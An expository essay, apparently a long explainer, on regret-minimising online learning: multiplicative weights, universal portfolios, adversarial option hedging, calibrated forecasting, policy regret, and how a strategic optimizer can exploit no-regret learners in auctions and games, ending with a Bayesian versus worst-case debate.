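Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, gives a short proof that this works. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights after $t$ rounds, so that $W_0 = N$. If the player loses a lot in some round, the advisers with most of the weight must have lost a lot, so the sum shrinks. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding makes this exact:

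$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \leq e^{-\eta \hat{\ell}_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

Multiplying over all the rounds gives $W_T \leq N e^{-\eta \hat{L} + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $\hat{L}$ is the player's total loss. But the sum can't be smaller than the best adviser's own weight, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that adviser's total loss is $L^*$. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

$$\hat{L} - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

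The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the regret is then at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. The proof requires no assumption about where the losses come from. A player who doesn't know $T$ in advance can lower the learning rate over time, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

The same bound gives a proof of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that a player in a zero-sum game can secure as much by revealing its probabilities first as it can when the opponent reveals first. Suppose a player using multiplicative weights reveals its probabilities in every round and the opponent makes the best reply. The player's average payoff can't exceed what it could secure by revealing first. But because its regret is small, the average can't fall far below what it could earn if the opponent revealed first. This shortfall shrinks to zero as the number of rounds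 grows, so the two amounts must be equal.

### A billion racing tipsters

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt described a bettor who knows nothing about horses but sees what other people bet before each race. Even with a billion people to follow, the bettor can do almost as well as the best of them. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, so after 10,000 races the bettor's regret, meaning the shortfall relative to the best person, is at most √(5,000 × 20.7), or about 322. That is 0.03 per race. With only a thousand people the bound would be 0.02 per race, so having a million times as many people increases it only slightly.

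The bound assumes losses between 0 and 1, but real bets have a wider range. A $1 bet at even money wins or loses $1, which doubles the bound to about 6 cents per race. If some advisers back horses at 10 to 1, the range is $11 and the bound is about 35 cents. If the best adviser makes 3 cents per $1 bet at even money, the bound guarantees a profit only after about 46,000 races, or more than 50 years of racing in Hong Kong. Steinhardt wrote that the bettor needs a relatively small number of races, which is true compared with a billion advisers but not with a gambler's career.

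The bettor will often do better than the bound, but no algorithm can guarantee a much better one. Bubeck proves this by supposing that every adviser's result is a coin toss. Any bettor is then right 5,000 times in 10,000 on average, while the luckiest of a billion advisers is right about 5,300 times. The bettor's regret is therefore about 300, even though no adviser had any skill. Harvey's best ticker-symbol strategy also looked good because it was the luckiest of many.

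The guarantee is useful only if somebody has picked a list of advisers that contains a good one and is much shorter than the list of all possible sequences of yes-or-no forecasts. If every possible sequence has its own adviser, one of them will be right every time, but there are $2^T$ advisers. Then $\ln N$ is $0.69T$ and the bound on the average regret is 0.59, which is worse than guessing at random.

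The guarantee is only relative to the advisers, so it helps to include one who never bets. That adviser loses nothing, so the player's expected loss is never more than the regret bound, however badly the other advisers do.

The player also has to see how every adviser did. This is easy with racing tips, but a gambler playing slot machines sees only the result of the machine just played. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of $\sqrt{7TN \ln N}$ on the total regret of EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for this situation. With ten machines and 10,000 plays, the average regret is at most 0.13 per play, compared with 0.01 for a player who sees every machine's result, but the bound is useless with a billion machines.

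### What a safe strategy gives up

A player in a zero-sum game can choose between the minimax strategy and a no-regret learner. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a guesser who tosses a coin breaks even on average, while one who always says heads makes about $400. Multiplicative weights makes at least $363, because its regret is at most 19 wrong guesses and a wrong guess earns $2 less than a right one. But a clever opponent could make it lose up to $37, whereas tossing a coin has an expected loss of zero against any opponent.

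*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines most of the advantages of minimax play and learning, for players who see only their own results. It starts by playing the minimax strategy in almost all rounds and following a learner in the rest. When the minimax strategy appears to be doing much worse than some alternative, the algorithm doubles the learner's share of rounds and restarts the learner. By then, the learner has gained enough to cover nearly everything it could lose in the next phase. The player's expected loss, compared with always playing the minimax strategy, is therefore never more than the gap between the best and worst results of a single round. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, the player's winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

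The minimax strategy has to use every available action some of the time, or the algorithm may miss the action that would exploit the opponent. The algorithm may also need many rounds. With the constants in the proof, the player is guaranteed to make at most about 6 more wrong guesses per 100 rounds than the best fixed guess would in a million rounds of matching pennies, but the bound for 1,000 rounds is too weak to be useful. The constants are probably pessimistic, because Müller and colleagues reported strong results in simulations of simple games.

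### Universal portfolios

An investor can get such a guarantee without any algorithm by splitting the money equally among $d$ shares and holding them. This leaves at least $1/d$ of what the best share would have earned. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) notes that the long-run growth rate is the same as the best share's, because a fixed factor of $1/d$ matters less and less as the money compounds.

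The information theorist Thomas Cover set a harder benchmark in *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996), first published in 1991. It is the best constant rebalanced portfolio, which keeps a fixed fraction of the money in each share by trading after every price change. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (Orton, 2021) shows why this benchmark is harder. Suppose one share's price alternately halves and doubles, and another's never changes. Someone who holds either share for 20 periods makes nothing. An investor who rebalances to keep half the money in each share multiplies it by 0.75 in the first period and by 1.5 in the second. The money grows by a factor of 9/8 every two periods, so $1 becomes $3.25 after 20.

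Cover's method spreads the starting money evenly over every possible mix and lets each part grow. The investor's final wealth $\hat{S}_T$ is then the average of what all the mixes would have earned. In Orton's example it is $2.34 after 20 periods. Mixes close to the best one do almost as well as it does, and a small share of the money always starts there. With $m$ shares this leads to

$$\hat{S}_T \geq \frac{S_T^*}{(T+1)^{m-1}},$$

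where $S_T^*$ is the wealth of the best mix. The loss in growth rate is at most $(m-1)\ln(T+1)/T$ per period, which shrinks towards zero. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, note that no method can improve on this logarithmic order against adversarial data.

The guarantee is much weaker over an investor's lifetime than it sounds. Stanford University described a test on two American shares, Iroquois and Kin Ark, over about 6,000 trading days ending in 1985. A dollar held in one became $8 and in the other $4, while the best rebalanced mix would have turned it into $74. The formula guarantees only $74/6,001, or about one cent. A later version of the method, in Cover and Ordentlich's *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, still guarantees only about 48 cents. According to Cover's 1991 paper, the universal portfolio actually reached about $39,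 far more than either guarantee. But Cover had picked these shares for their volatility, which rebalancing profits from.

Frequent rebalancing also costs money. Orton describes an extension of the method that accounts for commissions, but it compares the investor's returns with those of mixes after commissions, and these mixes may do no better than holding a single stock.

The benchmark also leaves out investors who change their mix of assets. In Orton's example, someone who held the volatile share only when it was about to double would have had $1,024 after 20 periods. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) notes that the logarithmic gap between an investor and the best changing sequence of portfolios can be as large as $T \ln d$, so no useful guarantee covers that sequence.

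### Hedging an option against any price path

Someone who sells an option can offset its eventual cost by trading the underlying share. The standard formula for an option's price, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, assumes that the share price follows a continuous random path with a known volatility. In *How to Hedge an Option Against an Adversary*, Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues asked what the seller would need to charge if an opponent chose the path.

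If a share's price changes only once, and by a limited amount, the seller of an option can avoid a loss without using probabilities. Suppose the share costs $100 and can move by up to 10%, and the option lets its owner buy the share for $100 afterwards. The seller charges $5 for the option and buys $50 worth of the share. If the price rises to $110, the option costs the seller $10, which the $5 charge and a $5 gain on the shares exactly cover. If the price falls to $90, the option costs the seller nothing, and the charge covers the $5 loss on the shares. The seller makes a profit on any smaller move.

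In the full game the seller trades many times, and the opponent's moves are limited in size. If each percentage move is written as a decimal and squared, the squares can't add up to more than a fixed total, and no single move can exceed a set size. Abernethy and colleagues proved that as the largest allowed move shrinks to zero, the price the seller needs approaches the Black–Scholes price, which is $3.99 for the example's total of 0.01. The opponent can do more harm with one 10% move than with many tiny ones whose squares add up to the same total, so the seller has to charge about a dollar more if large jumps are possible. Abernethy and colleagues credit an earlier paper by DeMarzo and colleagues with the idea of treating hedging as a problem of regret.

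This is good evidence that the Black–Scholes price doesn't depend on prices being truly random, but it gives an actual seller much less protection. If the share moves by at most 1% at a time, the general formula allows the necessary price to exceed the Black–Scholes price by more than $100, which is more than the share is worth. Moves in a real market also aren't limited by a budget. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, which alone would have used four times the total budget in the example.

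### Calibrated forecasts

Some forecasters publish probabilities instead of placing bets. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it says they will. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that an opponent can prevent any deterministic forecaster from being calibrated. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the frequency of rain never matches the forecast.

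In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Suppose the forecaster gives a chance of rain each day and an opponent decides whether it rains. The opponent may know the forecaster's method but has to decide before seeing that day's random draw. If the forecaster picks 49% or 51% at random, the opponent can't make it rain only on the 49% days. If it rains much more than half the time, the forecaster moves to higher numbers.

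Sergiu Hart found a short proof that a forecaster can be close to calibrated on any sequence of data. Suppose the opponent had to announce its probability of rain each day. The forecaster could repeat that number, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and would be close to calibrated after enough days. By the minimax theorem, some randomized method does as well without the announcement.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, so a calibrated record doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. Calibration also doesn't protect against adverse selection. If it rains every second day, a firm that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. But if the firm charges 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains the next day, a customer who has noticed the pattern will buy only before rainy days and make 50 cents on every contract.

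### When the opponent reacts

Regret compares the results of the player's choices with the results other choices would have had on the same sequence. If an opponent reacts to the player, different choices could have led to a different sequence. Arora and colleagues point out that the standard definition of regret then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's actual choices while the player makes different ones.

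This can mislead a bettor whose bookmaker watches for skill. Suppose the bettor can bet openly, with an edge of 3%, or in disguise, with an edge of 1%. The bettor always stakes the weekly limit, which starts at $1,000 and falls to $10 in any week after the bettor has bet openly.

| Habit over 100 weeks | Expected profit | Profit from the other choice, with the weekly limits unchanged |
|---|---|---|
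| Always bet openly | $59.70 | $19.90 |
| Always bet in disguise | $1,000 | $3,000 |

By the usual definition, the bettor who always bets openly has no regret, because disguised bets at the same small limits would have earned less. The bettor who always disguises bets earns almost 17 times as much but has a regret of $2,000. An algorithm that minimizes regret would therefore learn to bet openly, the less profitable habit.

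Arora and colleagues proposed measuring policy regret instead. Let $f_t$ be the player's loss in round $t$, which can now depend on everything the player has done so far. If $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are the player's actions and $y$ is a single action repeated throughout, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y).$$

The second term is what the player would have lost if they had repeated $y$ from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. Always betting openly has a policy regret of $940.30, and always betting in disguise has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also argues that ordinary regret has no natural meaning against an opponent who adapts.

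No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues' proof uses an opponent who looks only at the player's first action and punishes one of the possible actions forever, so a player who chooses it can't recover. Real bookmakers are sometimes nearly this unforgiving. The Massachusetts regulator found that most betting limits stayed the same even when a customer's record changed.

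A player can do better if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds. In Arora and colleagues' method, the player repeats each action for a block of rounds and gives the learning algorithm only the block's average result, which includes the effect of the opponent's reaction. With blocks of ten weeks, the bettor above would make at most $32.70 from a block of open bets and at least $90.10 from a block of disguised ones, so the algorithm would learn to use the disguise. The blocks slow learning. For a player who sees only the results of its own actions, the bound on total regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, and is larger for opponents with longer memories.

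In a game like matching pennies, where each round's payoff depends only on that round's moves, low ordinary regret still guarantees that a learner's average payoff won't fall much below the minimax value, however the opponent adapts. This guarantee doesn't cover the bettor and the bookmaker, because each week's limit depends on the week before.

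## Steering a model that learns

A learner with low regret does nearly as well as its best fixed choice would have done on the same sequence of data, but an opponent who knows how it learns can choose that sequence. This opponent may accept a loss now to change what the learner does later, as bettors do when they place bad bets to get a bookmaker to raise their limits. Researchers call this opponent the optimizer, and they have worked out how much it can gain against the standard learning algorithms and which algorithms prevent that gain.

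### Free at first, then a dollar

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in each of $T$ rounds. In one example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer with probability 1/2, 50 cents with probability 1/4 and a dollar with probability 1/4. The seller never sees the value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 25 cents a round on average, because the buyer accepts every time at 25 cents, half the time at 50 cents and a quarter of the time at a dollar. The most the seller can expect to earn this way is therefore $T/4$ dollars, or \$300 over 1,200 rounds.

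Suppose the buyer uses a no-regret algorithm such as multiplicative weights. For each of the three values, it keeps a running total of what buying has earned. Declining earns nothing, so it buys as long as the total is above zero. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges a dollar for the rest.

| Value of the item | Free items | Running total after 600 rounds | Loss per item at $1 | Round when the total reaches zero | Buyer pays | Buyer's final profit |
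|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 300 | $75 | $0.75 | 800 | $100 | $0 |
| $0.50 | 150 | $75 | $0.50 | 1,200 | $150 | $0 |
| $1.00 | 150 | $150 | $0 | Never | $150 | $150 |

When the item is worth 25 cents, the $75 total covers 100 purchases at a dollar, which takes 200 rounds. When it is worth 50 cents, the total lasts until the end. When it is worth a dollar, the later purchases break even, so the buyer has no reason to stop. The seller therefore makes a sale in every round from 600 to 800 and in half of the last 400. That brings in $200 + $200 = $400, or $T/6 + T/6 = T/3$.

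The buyer has no regret, because neither always buying nor always declining would have earned more at any of the three values. But when the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer could have kept $75 if it had stopped buying as soon as the price rose. Overall, the buyer makes $150, as much as it would with a fixed price of 50 cents.

A refined scheme leaves the buyer with almost no profit. The seller offers several bids, each cheap at first and expensive later, and times them so that the buyer keeps switching between them and takes the item in every round. Revenue then approaches $T/2$, the item's full average value over all $T$ rounds. The seller can set all the prices in advance and doesn't need to know how likely each value is.

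### Learners that follow running totals

The scheme works on any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose total reward is well behind another's. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total reward that action $i$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. A learner is mean-based if, for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows,

$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(\text{choose } i \text{ in round } t) \leq \gamma.$$

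Multiplicative weights is mean-based because the ratio of two actions' weights depends only on the gap between their total payoffs. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound, an action whose total is 300 behind has less than one chance in 1,000 of being chosen. EXP3, the version for players who see only their own results, also has a mean-based form.

A running total doesn't record when the rewards came, so a buyer with a total of $40 behaves the same way whether its last 50 purchases made or lost money. The seller can build up the total while this is cheap and draw it down later with high prices. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly, though its behaviour looks foolish to anyone who knows the seller's plan.

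A seller can still earn more than the fixed price would bring, even if the buyer never bids more than the item is worth. Suppose the item is worth a dollar to the buyer, and a bid of 50 cents always wins and costs 50 cents. A bid of 25 cents loses for the first 400 rounds, then always wins and costs 25 cents. The higher bid earns the buyer 50 cents a round from the start, while the lower one earns 75 cents a round after round 400. The lower bid's total doesn't catch up until round 1,200, so a buyer that chooses by total earnings pays twice as much as it needs to for 800 rounds.

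The seller earns about $350 this way, assuming that in the first 400 rounds the buyer bids 50 cents when the item is worth exactly 50 cents, even though the buyer gains nothing by doing so. Against mean-based buyers who never overbid, no auction earns more in the long run than one of this type, in which the winner pays its bid and the minimum winning bid falls over time.

### Committing to a strategy

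Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked the same question about any game between two players with a finite number of actions. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimizer would earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy $\alpha$ to which the learner then makes its best reply $b$:

$$V = \max_{\alpha,\, b}\ u_O(\alpha, b) \quad \text{where } b \text{ maximizes } u_L(\alpha, b).$$

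Here $u_O$ and $u_L$ are the average payoffs of the optimizer and the learner. If the learner has several best replies, the definition uses the one the optimizer prefers.

An optimizer can secure almost $V$ per round against any no-regret learner by playing $\alpha$ in every round, adjusted slightly so that $b$ is the learner's best reply by some margin $m$. Each time the learner plays anything else, it loses at least $m$ compared with playing $b$. If its regret is at most $R$, it can do this only about $R/m$ times, a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds because $R$ grows more slowly than $T$. The adjustment is always possible if each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than every mix of the others.

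The optimizer can sometimes earn much more than $V$ against a mean-based learner. The table gives a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer makes money only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't make a profit on average even when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

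Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The learner plays Left during the first half, and the optimizer earns nothing. By round 500 the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left loses its lead after 50 more rounds. Right then stays ahead until the end, because Middle needs all 500 rounds of Bottom to get back to 0. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

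### Swap regret

The learner in that game has no regret. It earned zero, and so would Middle or Right throughout, while Left would have lost 450. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret takes account of this. For each action, it looks only at the rounds when the learner played that action and finds the best single replacement for them. If $i_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for action $i$, swap regret is

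$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\pi(i_t),\,t} - r_{i_t,\,t} \right),$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the example it is 450.

An optimizer can't earn noticeably more than $V$ per round against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. If $\alpha_b$ is the optimizer's average play over the rounds when the learner played action $b$, then $b$ must be very nearly the learner's best reply to $\alpha_b$, because the learner has almost no swap regret. But $V$ is the most the optimizer can earn from any strategy paired with a best reply to it, so the optimizer averages at most about $V$ in these rounds, whichever action $b$ is. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

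If the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough. Switching to the second action in every round would change only the rounds in which the learner played the first, so ordinary regret already measures the gain from swapping the first action for the second. The buyer in the first example also had two options, but it chose separately for each of three values. If the item had always been worth 50 cents, the seller would have earned no more by giving it away for half the rounds and then charging a dollar than by charging 50 cents throughout.

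Low ordinary regret also protects the learner in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount. As in matching pennies, it keeps the learner's average payoff from falling much below its minimax value, so the optimizer can exceed its own minimax value by at most the learner's regret. In these games, the minimax and Stackelberg values are the same.

### Penalty kicks

The optimizer in a zero-sum game can still try to profit from the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) defines the optimizer's surplus as its earnings above the minimax value. The paper shows that, against a family of learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, an optimizer who knows the payoffs and the update rule can usually collect a surplus of the same order as the regret bound.

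A second paper, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), illustrates the problem with penalty kicks. In its simplified game, the kicker picks a side, the goalkeeper dives, and the kicker scores only if the goalkeeper goes the wrong way. This game is equivalent to matching pennies, and researchers have found that professionals play close to the minimax strategy, which here means choosing each side at random with equal probability.

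Suppose the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights over 1,000 kicks, with the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound, about 0.074. At first it dives left or right with equal probability. After a kick to the left, it dives left with a probability of 51.9%, so the kicker shoots right and has a 51.9% chance of scoring. The goalkeeper's totals for the two sides are then equal again, so it returns to even odds and the kicker repeats the two kicks. Over the 1,000 kicks, the kicker can expect about 9.3 more goals than the 500 expected from choosing sides by coin toss.

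The goalkeeper's regret bound of 18.6 goals is the sum of two equal terms, $\ln N/\eta$ and $\eta T/8$, and the kicker gains nearly all of the second by alternating kicks. In other games, an optimizer can gain a surplus of the same order as the first term by repeating its minimax strategy, because the learner tries bad replies for a while before dropping them. The kicker gains no surplus this way, because the kicker's minimax strategy is a coin toss and both dives are equally good replies to it.

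A higher learning rate shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The learner gives away the least with a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which still leaves a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over 100,000 kicks, alternating would earn about 93 extra goals, ten times as many as over 1,000 kicks. The gain per kick therefore shrinks towards zero, as the regret guarantee requires. *No Coin Left Behind* also proves that, with high probability, some form of alternation works in a zero-sum game with random payoffs.

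### Noise in the learner's feedback

A real goalkeeper would rely on imperfect scouting reports and might react less to each new kick as the record grew. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* adds both features to the model. The learner's totals contain random errors hidden from the optimizer, and the learner's learning rate falls over time.

If the rate falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the optimizer can still earn a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$, provided the errors average zero and have finite variance. The errors can be new in each round or accumulate from independent errors. The optimizer also has to change its play, because the surplus from repeating any fixed strategy typically stops growing.

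One way to steer a learner is to exploit how it chooses among equally good replies. The noise and the algorithm together determine how often the learner uses each reply. If some strategy beats the resulting average mix of replies, the optimizer can shift towards that strategy slowly enough that the mix barely changes. To find the strategy, the optimizer must know enough about the noise to predict the mix.

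In the penalty game this fails if the goalkeeper's dives average out to half left and half right, since no strategy beats that. The kicker then has to alternate. Alternating works if the goalkeeper keeps responding to each kick and the learning rate and the noise change little from one kick to the next.

Noise can give the learner some protection. If errors accumulate and the learning rate falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, the errors eventually push the goalkeeper almost entirely to one side. A single kick then hardly moves the goalkeeper, and the kicker doesn't know which side the goalkeeper favours. When the rate falls as $t^{-1/4}$, the surplus grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ without noise.

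### How hard it is to find the best plan

In games that are not zero-sum, an optimizer may know everything about the learner and still be unable to compute its best plan. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that no efficient method can always find a plan within a certain small loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Other researchers proved a similar result for multiplicative weights in 2025. The 2026 proof covers a wide range of mean-based learners and lets the optimizer use mixed strategies.

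The proof builds a game from a network of points, some of them linked. The optimizer can prepare a point to make the learner favour a matching action, then earn money from that action. If it prepares two linked points, the learner may switch to an action that earns the optimizer nothing. A very profitable plan therefore requires a large set of points with no links between them, and even approximating the largest such set is famously hard.

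This gives a learner little protection in practice. The proof concerns specially built games that get larger as the number of rounds grows. It rules out finding a nearly optimal plan, but an opponent may still find a profitable one. The seller who gave the item away for 600 rounds needed hardly any computation.

In zero-sum games, a good plan is easy to find. In every round, the optimizer works out the learner's current probabilities and makes its best reply to them. It earns at least the minimax value each time, and no other plan can beat this one by more than the learner's regret. A kicker who follows this rule, and shoots left whenever the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way, ends up alternating sides.

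### Bidders that can't be lured

A buyer can defend itself by comparing how it behaves when the item is worth different amounts. In the first example, when the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have made $50 by acting as it did at 25 cents and stopping at round 800. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that has low regret against this kind of imitation as well as against fixed bids. The seller's best response to this algorithm is to charge the best fixed price in every round.

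*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows how to make any no-regret algorithm strategically robust. When all bidders use a strategically robust algorithm, a seller who keeps changing the auction can't earn noticeably more per round than the best single auction would. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out what that auction is, and for a single buyer it amounts to the best fixed price.

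In Zhao's method, a bidder learns one rule for all its values instead of a separate bid for each. Under this rule, it never bids less for a higher value. For example, it might bid nothing on the lowest 40% of its values, 25 cents on the next 30% and 50 cents on the rest. These percentages replace the probabilities in an ordinary learning algorithm. After each round, the algorithm's reward for each bid is the rate at which the bidder's expected profit would change if that bid's percentage grew.

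The proof compares the seller's revenue with that of a truthful auction, one in which bidders do best by bidding their true values:

1. For each round, construct a truthful auction that would have given the item to the same bidder.
2. With Zhao's rewards, the seller's expected revenue minus the truthful auction's equals the amount by which always bidding zero would have outscored what the algorithms did.
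3. Over all rounds, this amount can't exceed the algorithms' combined regret.
4. No truthful auction earns more than Myerson's, so the seller can't beat Myerson's revenue by more than the combined regret either.

Multiplicative weights, which the seller exploited in the first example, is therefore robust when a bidder uses it in this way. With five possible bids and a million rounds, its regret is at most about $2,700. The simple scheme of free items followed by a dollar price would take about $83,000 more than the best fixed price from an ordinary mean-based buyer. (The proof assumes a continuous range of values, so the comparison holds for values spread narrowly around the three in the example.)

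The bidder must know how its own values are distributed and see what every possible bid would have won and cost. In the auction, a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. Most real auction formats meet these two conditions. In general games, by contrast, a learner needs some form of low swap regret to be safe.

### What the optimizer has to know

The seller in the first example needed to know only that the buyer was mean-based and roughly how many rounds there would be. Most of the other results assume the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs, and the results on surplus assume it also knows the learner's update rule. The optimizer can also lose some of its advantage if it doesn't know when the game will end, according to a study of contracts cited in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*.

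An optimizer that doesn't know the payoffs can try to learn them by playing, but this may take a long time. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, found games in which learning the Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions. Against a learner with no swap regret, the number of rounds grows only polynomially. Mean-based learners are easier to exploit, but they can be harder to learn about because they respond to the whole history of play, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones.

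Real markets differ from these models, mostly in ways that help the learner. The seller in the first example can supply the item for nothing, faces no competitors, and keeps the same buyer for the whole game. A real buyer could leave when the free items ran out, or somebody could notice the losses and switch the algorithm off. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended the refined scheme to several buyers in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*. Their version alternates between ordinary auctions and huge surcharges for the winner, and they describe it as "fairly impractical" and not a guide to practice.

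The closest real setting is online advertising, where software bids in many auctions run by the same company. A 2015 study of Microsoft's search engine Bing found that most bidders' behaviour was consistent with low regret. As Cai and colleagues note, the study didn't identify the bidders' algorithms, so it doesn't show that they were mean-based. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that minimum prices change over time even when an advertiser is the only bidder for a search term. This suggests that search engines adjust prices in response to past bids, but not that they set low prices to overcharge later.

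## Modelling the opponent or preparing for the worst

A player can try to predict what an opponent will do, or can choose a method that limits the damage whatever the opponent does. Bayesian statistics normally takes the first approach. A Bayesian player assigns a starting probability, or prior, to each model they consider possible, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Worst-case methods, such as minimax play and multiplicative weights, take the second approach. From 2012, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued on the forum LessWrong about whether opponents make worst-case methods necessary.

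In one of Steinhardt's examples, 99 of 100 envelopes contain a dollar and one contains an invoice for a dollar. A player may open one envelope or walk away. A player who considers only the worst case walks away, because any envelope could hold the invoice. A Bayesian with no reason to suspect a particular envelope opens one and expects to make 98 cents.

Steinhardt left out randomization to keep the example simple. If the player can randomize, the two approaches nearly agree, because a player who picks an envelope at random expects 98 cents wherever the bill is. But a Bayesian who thinks all the envelopes are equally good may open the first one, and an opponent who knows this will put the bill there.

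### The cost of modelling an opponent

A Bayesian can treat the opponent as another reasoner and try to work out its plan. Steinhardt objected that this takes a lot of computation, because the opponent's plan may depend on the player's, and that it works badly if the opponent is more complicated than the player's model of it.

The number of rules an opponent might follow grows quickly with the number of past rounds those rules take into account. A round of rock-paper-scissors can go nine ways, so if the opponent's next move depends only on the last round, there are $3^9$, or 19,683, possible rules. If it depends on the last two rounds, there are 81 situations and about $4 \times 10^{38}$ rules. A player can avoid listing all the rules by tallying the opponent's moves separately for each situation, but then has to see each situation many times. A model based on the last two rounds can also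 miss the pattern of an opponent whose moves depend on the last three.

Worst-case methods don't avoid this problem entirely, because a no-regret learner still needs a good list of advisers. Minimax play needs no list, but it wins less from weak opponents. Steinhardt accepted that Bayesian methods are better when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often a player facing an opponent has a good prior.

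A commenter suggested that someone who needs a guarantee could include that need in the payoffs. Steinhardt replied that a guarantee also shows in advance whether a method is good enough. Suppose a fund needs at least \$3 million to survive, and its two strategies would leave it with \$1 million and \$2 million at worst. A worst-case rule picks the second strategy, but since that strategy guarantees only \$2 million, the fund knows it should look for a third.

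### Explaining why a method works

Yudkowsky replied that Bayesian reasoning is meant to explain why a method works, not to be a set of algorithms, so if a worst-case method succeeds, there should be a Bayesian explanation.

Multiplicative weights has such an explanation in one important case. Suppose each adviser gives a probability $p$ to what actually happens and loses $-\ln p$. With a learning rate of 1, the algorithm multiplies the adviser's weight by $e^{\ln p}$, which is just $p$. This is Bayes' rule. If $N$ advisers start with equal weights, the combined forecast gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least $1/N$ of the probability that the best adviser gave it. Taking logarithms gives

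$$\text{Bayesian's total loss} \leq \text{best adviser's total loss} + \ln N.$$

This holds for any sequence, including one an opponent chose, so Bayesian updating also has a worst-case guarantee. Steinhardt had mentioned this connection and added that other ways of measuring error lead to different algorithms.

The measure used to compare models can matter a lot. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) describes a player who earns a dollar for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The player considers only two models, which put the chance of heads at 45% and 90%. The 90% model gives tails only a 10% chance, so after 100 flips with 70 heads, the data favour the 45% model by about 14 to 1. The player therefore learns to guess tails and earns an average of 30 cents a flip. If the player instead chose the model whose guesses earned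 more money, they would use the 90% model and earn an average of 70 cents a flip.

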